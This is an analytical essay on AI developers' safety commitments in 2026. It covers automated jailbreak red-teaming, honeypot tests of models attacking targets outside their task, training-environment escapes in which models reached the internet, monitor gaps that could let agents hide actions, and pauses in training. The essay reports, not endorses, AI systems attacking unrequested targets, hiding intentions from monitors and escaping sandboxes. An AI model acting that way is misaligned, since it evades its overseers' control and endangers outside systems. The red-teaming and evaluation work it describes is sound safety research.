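In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated red-teaming system had outperformed the people who entered its bounties for biological-weapons jailbreaks between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison covered eight questions, each tested against three generations of classifiers. In 23 of the 24 combinations, the system found a more severe jailbreak than the best human entry, and in the other it tied. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks to months.

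Anthropic published more detail in November, when it named the system Anvil. The Chinese technology news outlet 智东西 reports in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) that participants in one bounty spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others.

If a developer pledges to hold back a model until outside testers have attacked it for 400 hours without success, the pledge should also specify how capable the testers must be. Otherwise the number of hours means little. On seven of the eight questions, testers in that bounty found no high-severity jailbreak in more than 400 hours, although a better attacker could find serious weaknesses within two days.

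Anthropic's previous best automated system completed 75 of 124 cyber tasks despite the safeguards, while the newer Anvil completed 118 with a similar budget. A company that had tested only with the older system would have concluded that its safeguards held on 40% of the tasks, when they held on at most 5%.

People are still useful as attackers. Anthropic took samples of the human and automated attacks and had Claude sort them into 54 kinds. People and Anvil both found 30 of these, people alone found 18, and Anvil alone found six. The kinds only people found were generally less effective, with a median score of 0.38 compared with 0.65 for Anvil's. But they made up a third of the total, so a company that stopped its bounties could leave some weaknesses untested. The counts are approximate because they depend on the samples and on how Claude grouped the attacks.

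The results for cyberattacks depend heavily on what counts as a success. Outside experts tested 22 of 24 combinations of task and model and reported breaking the safeguards in 11. Anthropic accepted only two of these because it required the protected model to have done all the work itself. Anvil succeeded in all 24 under this strict rule. The rule is sensible for measuring one model's safeguards, but a criminal wouldn't care which model did which part of the work, so the experts' count of 11 may be more relevant than Anthropic's count of two for judging real-world danger.

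Anvil also measures how much the cyber safeguards slow an attacker down. Most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on, and the largest increase was 28-fold. That could be prohibitive for a person typing by hand, but it is mainly an added expense for an automated attacker. Thousands of suspicious messages also give the company more chances to notice the attack, so testers should record whether monitoring would have closed the account before the attack succeeded.

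Outsiders can't easily copy Anvil using ordinary access to Claude. When Anthropic turned on the attacking model's own safeguards, the safeguards blocked 97% of its sessions, 85% of them at the first request. But Anvil becomes more effective as the model behind it improves, and these safeguards would not stop someone who had an equally capable model without them. A company should therefore repeat its tests when such models become freely available.

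Anthropic designed this comparison, ran it and graded the results. This is typical of the field, and Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes that companies still do much of their testing internally. But this result is easier to believe because it reflects poorly on Anthropic's own safeguards.

### Repair and retest

After testers find a jailbreak, the company repairs the safeguard and tests it again. The easiest method is to replay the old jailbreaks. OpenAI does this to make sure that Astra resists attacks found in earlier rounds, and also runs new automated attacks. The new attacks are essential because a company can block every jailbreak it knows about without making new ones much harder to find.

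Anthropic's work on a different safeguard shows how much results can differ between replayed and adaptive attacks. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop users from extracting its models' hidden reasoning. As it improved these classifiers, the share of replayed attacks they missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4%, a factor of nearly 80. But for Anvil, which adapts its attacks, the number of requests needed for half of its sessions to succeed against Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 2,631 to 9,003, a factor of only about 3.4.

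Results on real traffic were also mixed. The success rate of attempts to extract reasoning fell from 33.8% to zero on Claude Fable 5.1, but only from 18.6% to 8.1% on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic was improving other protections at the same time, so the classifiers may not have caused all of the decline.

A commitment can require both kinds of test (the figures are invented):

> Before testing begins, we publish the harms that our safeguards must prevent and the pass mark below. An outside team then spends 30 days attacking the version we intend to release, using our classifiers' scores and the strongest automated attacker available to us. The safeguards pass if no single jailbreak gets full answers to more than one of the 20 questions in the annex, and if they block fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations. After any repair, the team replays all known jailbreaks and spends ten more days looking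 for new ones. We publish the kinds of traffic that each safeguard does not cover. If anyone finds a jailbreak after release that would have caused the safeguards to fail this test, we fix the safeguards within seven days or switch off the affected capability until we have.

The rule on traffic would have required Anthropic to disclose the gap in its coverage of contractors once it knew about it.

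### Testing the protection of the weights

Refusals and classifiers are little use against someone who has stolen the weights, because a thief can run the model without the classifiers and retrain it not to refuse. Companies test the security of their weights by hiring people to break in. Anthropic's 2024 plans for ASL-3 included outside penetration testers, simulated attacks by a dishonest employee and through a supplier's compromised software, and attempts to enter its buildings. Anthropic also planned to use fake model weights to detect intruders who tried to take them. OpenAI's framework requires similar attacks on its systems for models with High capability, and regular checks by outside auditors.

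A company can pass a security test against ordinary thieves and still be vulnerable to an employee with unusual skill and access, so it matters which attackers a test covers. In May 2025, Anthropic amended its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence.

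Companies publish few results of these tests, since a list of weaknesses would help thieves. Anthropic's October 2026 update gives more detail than most. The company had built a prototype of its main systems under extreme security, largely to find out how much this would slow its work, but had given less attention to physical security. It has since added goals for protecting its data centres.

### Testing the model's own actions

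A model can do damage even when its user has asked for nothing harmful, as the attacks during testing in 2026 showed. OpenAI's framework lists several ways to argue that a model won't cause severe harm by itself. The company can show that the model can't act alone, that its values or its obedience to instructions will restrain it, that monitors will catch it, or that the surrounding system gives it no way to act. Astra is too capable for the first argument, so OpenAI relies on a combination of the others.

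OpenAI placed honeypots, or bait, around the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether Astra would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol went after these forbidden targets in 56% of runs, or 48% according to OpenAI's launch page. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. In another test, an automated reviewer rejected one of Astra's actions, and Astra never tried to get around the decision.

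AISI got the opposite ranking. In September it reported that a pre-release version of Astra carried out an unrequested simulated attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | OpenAI's test | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Extremely hard or impossible tasks, with bait nearby | Simulated cyber work, with other targets outside the task |
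| Safeguards | Observing but not blocking | OpenAI's cyber classifiers off |
| What counted | Any attempt to reach a forbidden target | A completed attack on an outside target |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 6.3% |

The last difference in the set-ups could explain why Astra did worse than its predecessor in AISI's simulation. Completing an attack takes ability as well as willingness. Suppose that both models tried to attack in 35% of runs, and that Astra succeeded in 83% of its attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 18%:

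- Astra: 0.35 × 0.83 ≈ 29%
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.35 × 0.18 ≈ 6%

Astra made no attempts in OpenAI's test but made them at least 29.2% of the time in AISI's. This difference can't be explained by saying that the models are equally willing and Astra is better at it.

Astra may have learned to behave well in the specific situation OpenAI tested. OpenAI designed the test after the Hugging Face incident, which had also led it to strengthen its alignment training. Astra may also have been cautious in that test because it suspected the tasks were deliberately impossible. In AISI's test, an attack may have seemed harmless because Astra suspected the environment was fake. AISI's runs with and without an explicit limit on internet access showed that the wording of the instructions also matters.

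The two results are compatible if Astra's restraint depends on the situation. OpenAI's test is good evidence that the company corrected a specific fault in GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither its 0% nor AISI's 29.2% is a general rate of misbehaviour. The figures also don't show how often customers would see a completed attack, because no safeguard blocked the models in OpenAI's test and AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers.

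OpenAI monitors Astra whenever it uses tools for customers. If the monitor detects a possible unauthorised action, the task stops, or the user may have to review the action before Astra continues. User review is a reasonable check when the model has misunderstood its instructions, but it offers no protection if the user wants an attack to succeed. Monitoring is also less reliable with Astra than with earlier models, because Astra can sometimes hide its intentions when told to.

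A more useful test would repeat AISI's simulation with OpenAI's monitors switched on and count how many attacks they stopped in time. If the monitors stopped 95%, Astra would still complete an attack in about 1.5% of runs (0.292 × 0.05). Even a much lower rate could be too high for a model that customers run many thousands of times a day, so OpenAI would need to set an acceptable rate before seeing the result.

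## Holding back training or release

A developer whose safeguards aren't ready for a dangerous model can stop training, stop using the model internally, delay its release, or release it only to vetted users. OpenAI did all four in 2026. Its handling of Astra is the first public case in which a company had to apply a written promise to halt development.

### What each measure prevents and costs

Only halting training prevents a more capable model from being created. It also removes the danger of the training itself, which is greatest in reinforcement learning (RL), where a model practises tasks, often with working tools, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. A halt leaves the developer's computers idle and delays every later product. Existing versions of the model stay on the company's servers, where a thief could still copy them and staff could still run them.

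A complete halt also blocks some of the work needed to end it, since a company has to train a model to learn whether a new training method improves its behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company continued smaller training runs in August while it held back its largest one. It also moved safety and alignment work into its new, more secure environments before other research.

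Stopping internal use keeps a model away from the company's own code and networks. OpenAI restricted internal use after the Hugging Face incident in July. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. The more work staff have handed over to a model, the more a halt disrupts the company. A halt also delays safety testing, because testers have to run a model to examine it.

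Delaying a model's release protects only against misuse by outsiders, and the developer loses revenue. If the model is good at finding security flaws, defenders also have to wait for its help. Dangers inside the company may even grow if staff use the model heavily in the meantime.

Release to vetted users preserves some of the revenue and much of the benefit to defenders. OpenAI has done this in two ways. It gave GPT-6 Cyber only to approved customers, so safety depended mainly on choosing them well. It released Astra widely but reserved the most advanced cyber capabilities for a group of testers, with approved defenders to follow, so safety also depends on safeguards that keep everyone else from using those capabilities. Under both approaches, independent researchers and small firms with a legitimate need but no track record are likely to wait longest for access.

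### Astra from July to September 2026

OpenAI's first pause in training probably had little to do with Astra's rating. On 18 August the company disclosed that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, but it gave no dates. It described the pause in the past tense. If the two weeks were over by then, the pause began by 4 August, at least two days before OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra. It reached that conclusion on the evening of 6 August, after tests over the previous few days.

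In September, OpenAI said the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to harden the training infrastructure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company saying the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The incident is still the better explanation for the pause, given the dates and the September account.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

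As of 18 August, OpenAI was still holding back a significant number of Astra workloads and its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was meant to train future versions of Astra. It wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead with that run. It restarted the run on 28 August, when its new safety and security requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

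On 1 September, four days after restarting the run, OpenAI announced that it had rated Astra Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning.

### What OpenAI had published by the release

The halt clause for cybersecurity in OpenAI's April 2025 framework applies until the company has specified "safeguards and security controls standards" that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

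OpenAI appears not to have published a revised framework by 3 September. On 18 August it wrote that it "will evolve" its framework, and its 1 September announcement still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company's practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks, so the new document isn't the expected update to it.

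OpenAI had described many of its new safeguards by then, including the tighter isolation and wider monitoring. A standard would also specify how well those safeguards have to work. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had set "higher bars" for the training environment of its larger runs, but the announcement doesn't specify them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, had criticised the April 2025 text for the same weakness, arguing that its sections on safeguards generally don't address the level of assurance and that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

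### Two readings of the halt clause

On the reading most favourable to OpenAI, it kept its pledge. The halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and OpenAI made that determination on 1 September. By then it had set requirements for training and had restarted the largest run only after putting them in place. The clause requires the company to specify standards but not to publish them, and the sentence about updating the framework states an expectation rather than a promise. OpenAI also did more than the clause literally required by restricting its work on Astra before the determination and by implementing controls it only had to specify.

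On the other reading, OpenAI broke the pledge in August. The framework calls for "extreme caution" both with models that have reached Critical and with models that the company forecasts will reach it. OpenAI was treating Astra as a possible Critical model from 7 August, and on 18 August it was still defining and introducing its security requirements while some training of Astra continued. The pledge to "halt further development" has no exception for work that meets interim controls. Fortune also understood the framework as a commitment to pause development at the threshold to give the company time to work out further protections.

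The disagreement is over when the clause began to apply. If it applied from the formal rating, a company can avoid ever halting by continuing to train a suspect model until its standards are complete, and only then declaring the model Critical. If it applied from the first warning, OpenAI was required to halt fully from 7 August until its standards were complete, but it halted only partially.

OpenAI probably complied with the literal wording of the halt clause, provided that its internal requirements amounted to a Critical standard, which outsiders cannot confirm. For models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, the framework requires additional safeguards during development, but the word "halt" appears only next to the threshold itself. OpenAI did not carry out the halt that many readers would have expected, and it did not update the framework first, although it had expected to.

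### The pauses and restricted releases compared

| Case in 2026 | Trigger | Action | Duration | Condition for resuming or widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | Incident: Hugging Face | Paused RL training on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's Astra, August | Threshold: Critical not ruled out | Paused Astra work that fell short of new controls; held the largest RL run | Largest run held until 28 August, some smaller runs for longer | New controls for each workload; more evidence of alignment for the largest run |
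| OpenAI, 20 September | Incident: a model in training reached the internet | Stopped RL training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Attacks on the research systems, then repairs |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | Withheld the release | Since September | The model meets OpenAI's safety standards |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Threshold: rated Critical | Released only to vetted customers | Since 5 November | Each customer passes vetting |
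| Anthropic, summer | Incidents: models broke into real systems during tests | Halted outside cyber tests; paused riskier RL environments | Several weeks for the RL environments | Stricter rules for testing and training |
| Anthropic's next model | General concern about safety and security | Postponed the first stage of training | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |

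Incidents caused three of the seven restraints, including the broadest stop. OpenAI's halt clause would not have required either of the company's two pauses after incidents. The clause applies only at Critical, and the model behind most of the July attack was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring that model because it underestimated the model's capabilities. A promise based only on capability thresholds fails if the company underestimates a model, because it won't know that it should stop.

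The September incident also tested the conditions under which OpenAI had resumed training in August. A model reached the internet 23 days after the company restarted its largest run under the new requirements. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concluded that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face incident were insufficient.

In this case, OpenAI's detection worked better than its shutdown process. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the model was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog when it found a gap in the network filters and consulted an outside chatbot. Staff were soon reviewing the alert, but the expected automatic shutdown did not happen. The run continued for about two and a half hours, far beyond the 30-minute limit in OpenAI's rule for its most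 severe alerts. In November OpenAI announced Control Room, which its *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the only one of the seven that a company held back because of the model's own performance in safety tests. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI gave up on releasing Astra's successor in September after it did worse in such tests. In November, OpenAI said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, which leaves open whether it will release the model later.

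The framework's release pledge probably covers this decision. A successor to a Critical model would presumably be Critical too, and the pledge bars OpenAI from releasing such a model without sufficient protection against the model's own harmful actions. Alignment is one of the protections the company can rely on, so a worse alignment result weakens its argument for release even if no capability has changed.

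The threshold led OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-6 Cyber without a pause. OpenAI could restrict the model from the first day because it had already built the controls and access programme for Astra. This was restrained compared with an ordinary release, which would have reached more people, but OpenAI had deliberately trained GPT-6 Cyber to be better at security work than Astra.

Anthropic's summer pauses followed the intrusions it found in its own test records. Its policy has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, so no threshold required the pauses.

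### Conditions for resuming

A condition for resuming is useful only if a developer can fail to meet it. In August, OpenAI made resuming its largest run conditional on more evidence of alignment, but it did not publish what evidence would be enough. Both the company and outsiders would therefore have found it difficult to show whether OpenAI had met the condition.

The conditions in September were more concrete. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had teams of AI agents try to escape its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration mistakes in OpenAI's own services. They escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed RL training and internal use on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training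 after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models to search and browse using a stored copy of the web, with no live internet access. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that the company requires a new round of simulated attacks before each frontier training run, and that it did not resume training the model involved in the incident.

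Researchers gave the attacking agents source code and hints, which made the test harder for the protections to pass. OpenAI did not find a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out a more difficult route. OpenAI judged the protections sufficient and acknowledged that future models might find other gaps.

On 22 October, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that the groups had not verified the fixes.

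Three days before resuming training, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because nobody yet knows how to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. Documentation would at least record what the company believed when it resumed, so that after an incident people could identify which belief was wrong.

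A halt clause could use all three kinds of trigger and specify how a pause ends (the tests, annex and figures are invented):

> This clause applies from the day a model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, a model fails an alignment test in the annex, or we can no longer rule out that a model has reached the upper threshold. Within 24 hours, we stop training that model and every model built on it, and staff use that model only to diagnose and repair the problem. Before resuming, we publish the standard our protections must meet. An outside team then attacks the protections for ten days and confirms in writing that they meet the standard. After a failed alignment test, the model must also pass a new test we did not use in training. We publish the dates of each pause and a list of the work that continued.

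Under this clause, OpenAI would have had to stop on 6 August, whatever date it chose for the formal rating. The required list would have shown how much of Astra's development continued. The new test keeps a company from ending a pause by training its model to pass the test that the model failed.

The trigger for incidents has a serious drawback, because it gives a company good reason to search its records less carefully. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Tribune. If each case had required a separate ten-day pause, the pauses would have totalled more than 1,000 days. A drafter could have one pause cover all incidents with the same cause, or exempt past incidents that the company finds and discloses itself, as long as it has already fixed the cause.

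### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of data. The report relies on a blog post by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei.

Amodei said the delay was a precaution and that no specific security breach had prompted it. He cited three concerns: software vulnerabilities that models could exploit, alignment, and AI systems that help build their successors. Anthropic had already found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, and it wanted more time to strengthen those systems.

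The third concern matches the research threshold that Anthropic declared it had met on 10 November, but Mint doesn't report that the threshold caused the delay. Unless Anthropic says the two are connected, the delay is better evidence of voluntary caution than of keeping a promise. The delay also leaves much of the danger behind this concern in place, because current models can continue to speed up the company's research while pretraining waits. Staff could also use the six weeks to improve the methods for the next run. The finished model might then be less than six weeks late, or arrive on the new schedule with greater abilities.

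### The price of restraint

OpenAI has not published what its pauses cost in money. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its research from the stricter security, and estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it watches. Over a year, monitoring could slow the company more than the pauses did. If OpenAI had a fixed amount of computing power and used all of it to run monitored models:

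- Time lost to the two training pauses: 14 + 11 = 25 days
- Time lost to monitoring in a year: 365 × 0.2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 61 days

The second figure is an upper limit, because training also includes calculations that don't require this monitoring, and the company can buy more computers. But it suggests that a company's willingness to pay for permanent safeguards may matter more than its willingness to pause for two weeks.

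Safeguards can also burden customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's would at first be more disruptive than it ultimately intended and could slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

The drawback that companies mention most is losing ground to competitors. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that OpenAI said at the end of November it had stopped training and testing its most capable models in September despite the competitive losses. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay significant because only a few months often separate the leading American companies. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it in a six-week delay (6 ÷ 13 ≈ 46%), unless its rivals slowed down too.

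## Changing the commitment when competitors do not follow

A company that would fall behind competitors by keeping a scaling commitment can rewrite the commitment instead. A pledge to pause doesn't constrain a developer while its models are weak. Developers have the most reason to change the pledge when a model nears a threshold, the promised safeguards aren't ready and a rival is close behind.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 because it expected to face a situation in which pausing alone would make the world less safe, since careless developers would go ahead. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

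### What Anthropic dropped and what replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to keep the risk from its models "below acceptable levels" whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 removed this requirement and separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it commits to itself is widest for AI that can automate research. It recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by leading states and the developer's own chief executive, could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promises less in its own plans, which include monitoring and security research, saying that it can't guarantee the safety of such advanced AI alone.

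Anthropic now uses the Frontier Safety Roadmap to push staff to build safeguards. It can change the roadmap's goals, but promises to "strive to avoid" weakening them simply because it can't reach them. It now justifies decisions to continue in its Risk Reports, where it must explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks and admit when the risk is significant in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous.

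If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on its rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead, it must also compare its models and protections with theirs, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and list what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. The old policy required Anthropic to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards, while the new one usually requires it to explain why it did not stop.

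### What the appendix on competitors still requires

Version 3.0 has an appendix with three commitments that depend on competitors. Only two of them can require a delay.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained | Ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
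| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay as needed until it does | Anthropic assesses their protection as best it can |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better protection, which Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | No duty to delay |

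Version 3.0 defines "highly capable" by Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The company declared in November that it had met a later version of that threshold, so whether it must now delay probably depends on its competitors.

The first commitment is unlikely to apply in a close race. Even if it did, the delay could last only as long as the company's lead. For example, a company that was three months ahead but needed nine months to finish its safeguards could end the delay with six months of safeguard work left.

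The second commitment fails if even one relevant competitor is careless. Suppose there are five competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of having strong protections. The chance that all five have them is 0.8^5, or about 33%.

Neither duty to delay applies when several companies are close together and at least one has weak protections. Competition is most dangerous in that situation, and the old pledge would have put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but this adds no obligation because any company has that freedom. Anthropic kept an appendix on competitors in version 3.4, the July version.

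### OpenAI's clause on weaker safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has dealt with competitors since April 2025. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability. It must meet three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
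- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI needs firm evidence about a rival before it may relax its commitment, while Anthropic needs firm evidence about its rivals before it must delay. Companies rarely know much about each other's unreleased models or internal security, and when the evidence is unclear, OpenAI's promise stays in force but Anthropic has no duty to delay.

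OpenAI's third condition is easy to meet if the rival has almost no safeguards, so the first one matters most. Whether a weaker safeguard adds much risk depends on whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Suppose weakening a safeguard would let 100 people misuse OpenAI's model. The change adds 10 dangerous users if 90 of those people would otherwise have used the rival's model, but 80 if only 20 would have.

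This reasoning works only for misuse by outsiders. A rival's carelessness does not reduce the damage that OpenAI's own model could do by breaking out of a test environment. The clause would be safer if OpenAI limited it to safeguards against misuse.

### The case against a lone pledge

Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If one developer pauses, others carry on, and those with the weakest protections set the pace.
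2. A developer at the frontier does useful safety research and can influence the rest of the industry, but loses much of that ability if it falls behind.
3. A developer that keeps a rigid promise to pause alone can therefore increase the total risk.

The conclusion depends on how much influence the developer has. Suppose that its own models carry a 1% risk of catastrophe, its rivals' models carry a 5% risk, and a pause removes the developer's share but raises the rivals' share by a fraction x (all figures invented):

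- Risk removed by the pause: 1 percentage point
- Risk added by the pause: 5x percentage points
- The pause increases total risk only if 5x > 1, so x must be above 20%

If the developer's models carry a 3% risk, x must be above 60%. The argument is weaker than it first appears, because the old pledge required a pause only when Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which is when its share of the risk would have been highest. But rivals' models would probably be getting more dangerous at the same time, which would lower the necessary fraction.

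### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite at Anthropic and had worked with METR in 2023 on the original idea of scaling commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He wanted the policies to push companies to build safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to create wider agreement about the risks.

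Karnofsky points out that METR suggested an escape clause in its first article on responsible scaling. A developer could keep scaling if others' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and it had exhausted other ways to prevent the danger, including intensive advocacy for regulation. But it would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic also warned in its earlier policies that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that its commitments were firmer.

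Karnofsky now thinks the escape clause relied too much on capability tests. Nine months after Anthropic added its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, it still lacked compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. He expects companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone", unable to show that the risk is either low or high. He fears that a company that paused alone during that period would seem to be raising a false alarm, and that governments would not act.

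Anthropic gives a similar account in its announcement and adds that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also argues that some of the higher safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND describes its top level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining its higher levels to be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat their purpose.

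Karnofsky's best argument concerns the pressure that the old pledge created inside Anthropic. He saw no plausible way to protect model weights from state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it just as much. Staff therefore knew that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't believe this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. GovAI treats this incentive as a second justification for the rewrite, alongside competition, and notes that it could lead to a misleading picture of the risk.

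If Karnofsky is right, lighter consequences should produce more honest determinations. The evidence since February is mixed. Anthropic declared its research threshold met in November, which would have had far heavier consequences under a policy that required a pause, but it also had a legal reason to disclose the finding to investors. In May, it made its upper biological threshold harder to reach in one important respect, shortly before finding that Mythos 5 fell below it. Dropping the pledge may therefore not have removed the pressure on these determinations.

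Karnofsky thinks achievable goals work better than ideal ones, just as a runner improves more by chasing a personal best than the world record. His main example is Anthropic's resistance to biological jailbreaks, which he believes would not have reached its current level without the old policy, because dozens of decisions across different teams had to support the same goal. He attributes this mostly to having a public goal that the leadership supported, and he thinks embarrassment at missing it would still be a strong incentive without the threat of a pause.

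The example also supports the other side, because Anthropic built those protections under a policy that could have delayed its models. Nobody can tell how much embarrassment alone would have achieved. Karnofsky concedes that it is "very much an open question" whether the Roadmap will be as powerful.

### Whether rivals would carry on

Critics of the first premise see a coordination problem, in the form of a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, but every company would rather they all held back than all raced. An enforceable agreement would make them all better off, and a company that announces it will race makes that agreement harder to reach.

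Karnofsky replies that this isn't the situation. He thinks some companies close to the frontier would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity, and that a voluntary industry-wide pause isn't plausible at present. If he is right, a binding agreement would have to be imposed on some companies by law. He also predicts that no frontier company will slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this.

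So far the record mostly supports that prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026, but for days or weeks, and usually after an incident rather than because a threshold required it. These pauses show that a leading company can stop briefly and remain a leading company, but they are little evidence of what would happen in a pause lasting years, which is what Karnofsky feared the old policy could lead to.

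### Whether safety work needs the frontier

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top," in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and competition for staff and customers leads other companies to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

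He also concedes that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Both points weaken the second premise. Mowshowitz takes them up in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic draws other companies into a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as a race to adopt its safety practices. If those practices are inadequate, as he believes, spreading them doesn't make up for the race to superintelligence.

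Safety research can also continue during a pause in training. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has continued smaller research projects while it postpones training its next model. In recent months the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and more than 100 others are to follow. Slowing down seems to have increased its safety work, at least in the short term. After several years, though, a paused company would be studying models much weaker than those its rivals were building.

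The people who decide whether a pause would harm the world also have a conflict of interest, because they profit if the company doesn't pause. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* complained that other participants had barely mentioned this. The conflict is a good reason to have someone without a financial stake judge whether the argument's premises hold in a particular case, though it doesn't refute the argument.

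### Reliance and trust

Zvi Mowshowitz devoted the first of his two responses to whether Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he asks how far the company benefited from people acting on its promises. He objects that people had relied on the pledge and that breaking it makes later coordination harder.

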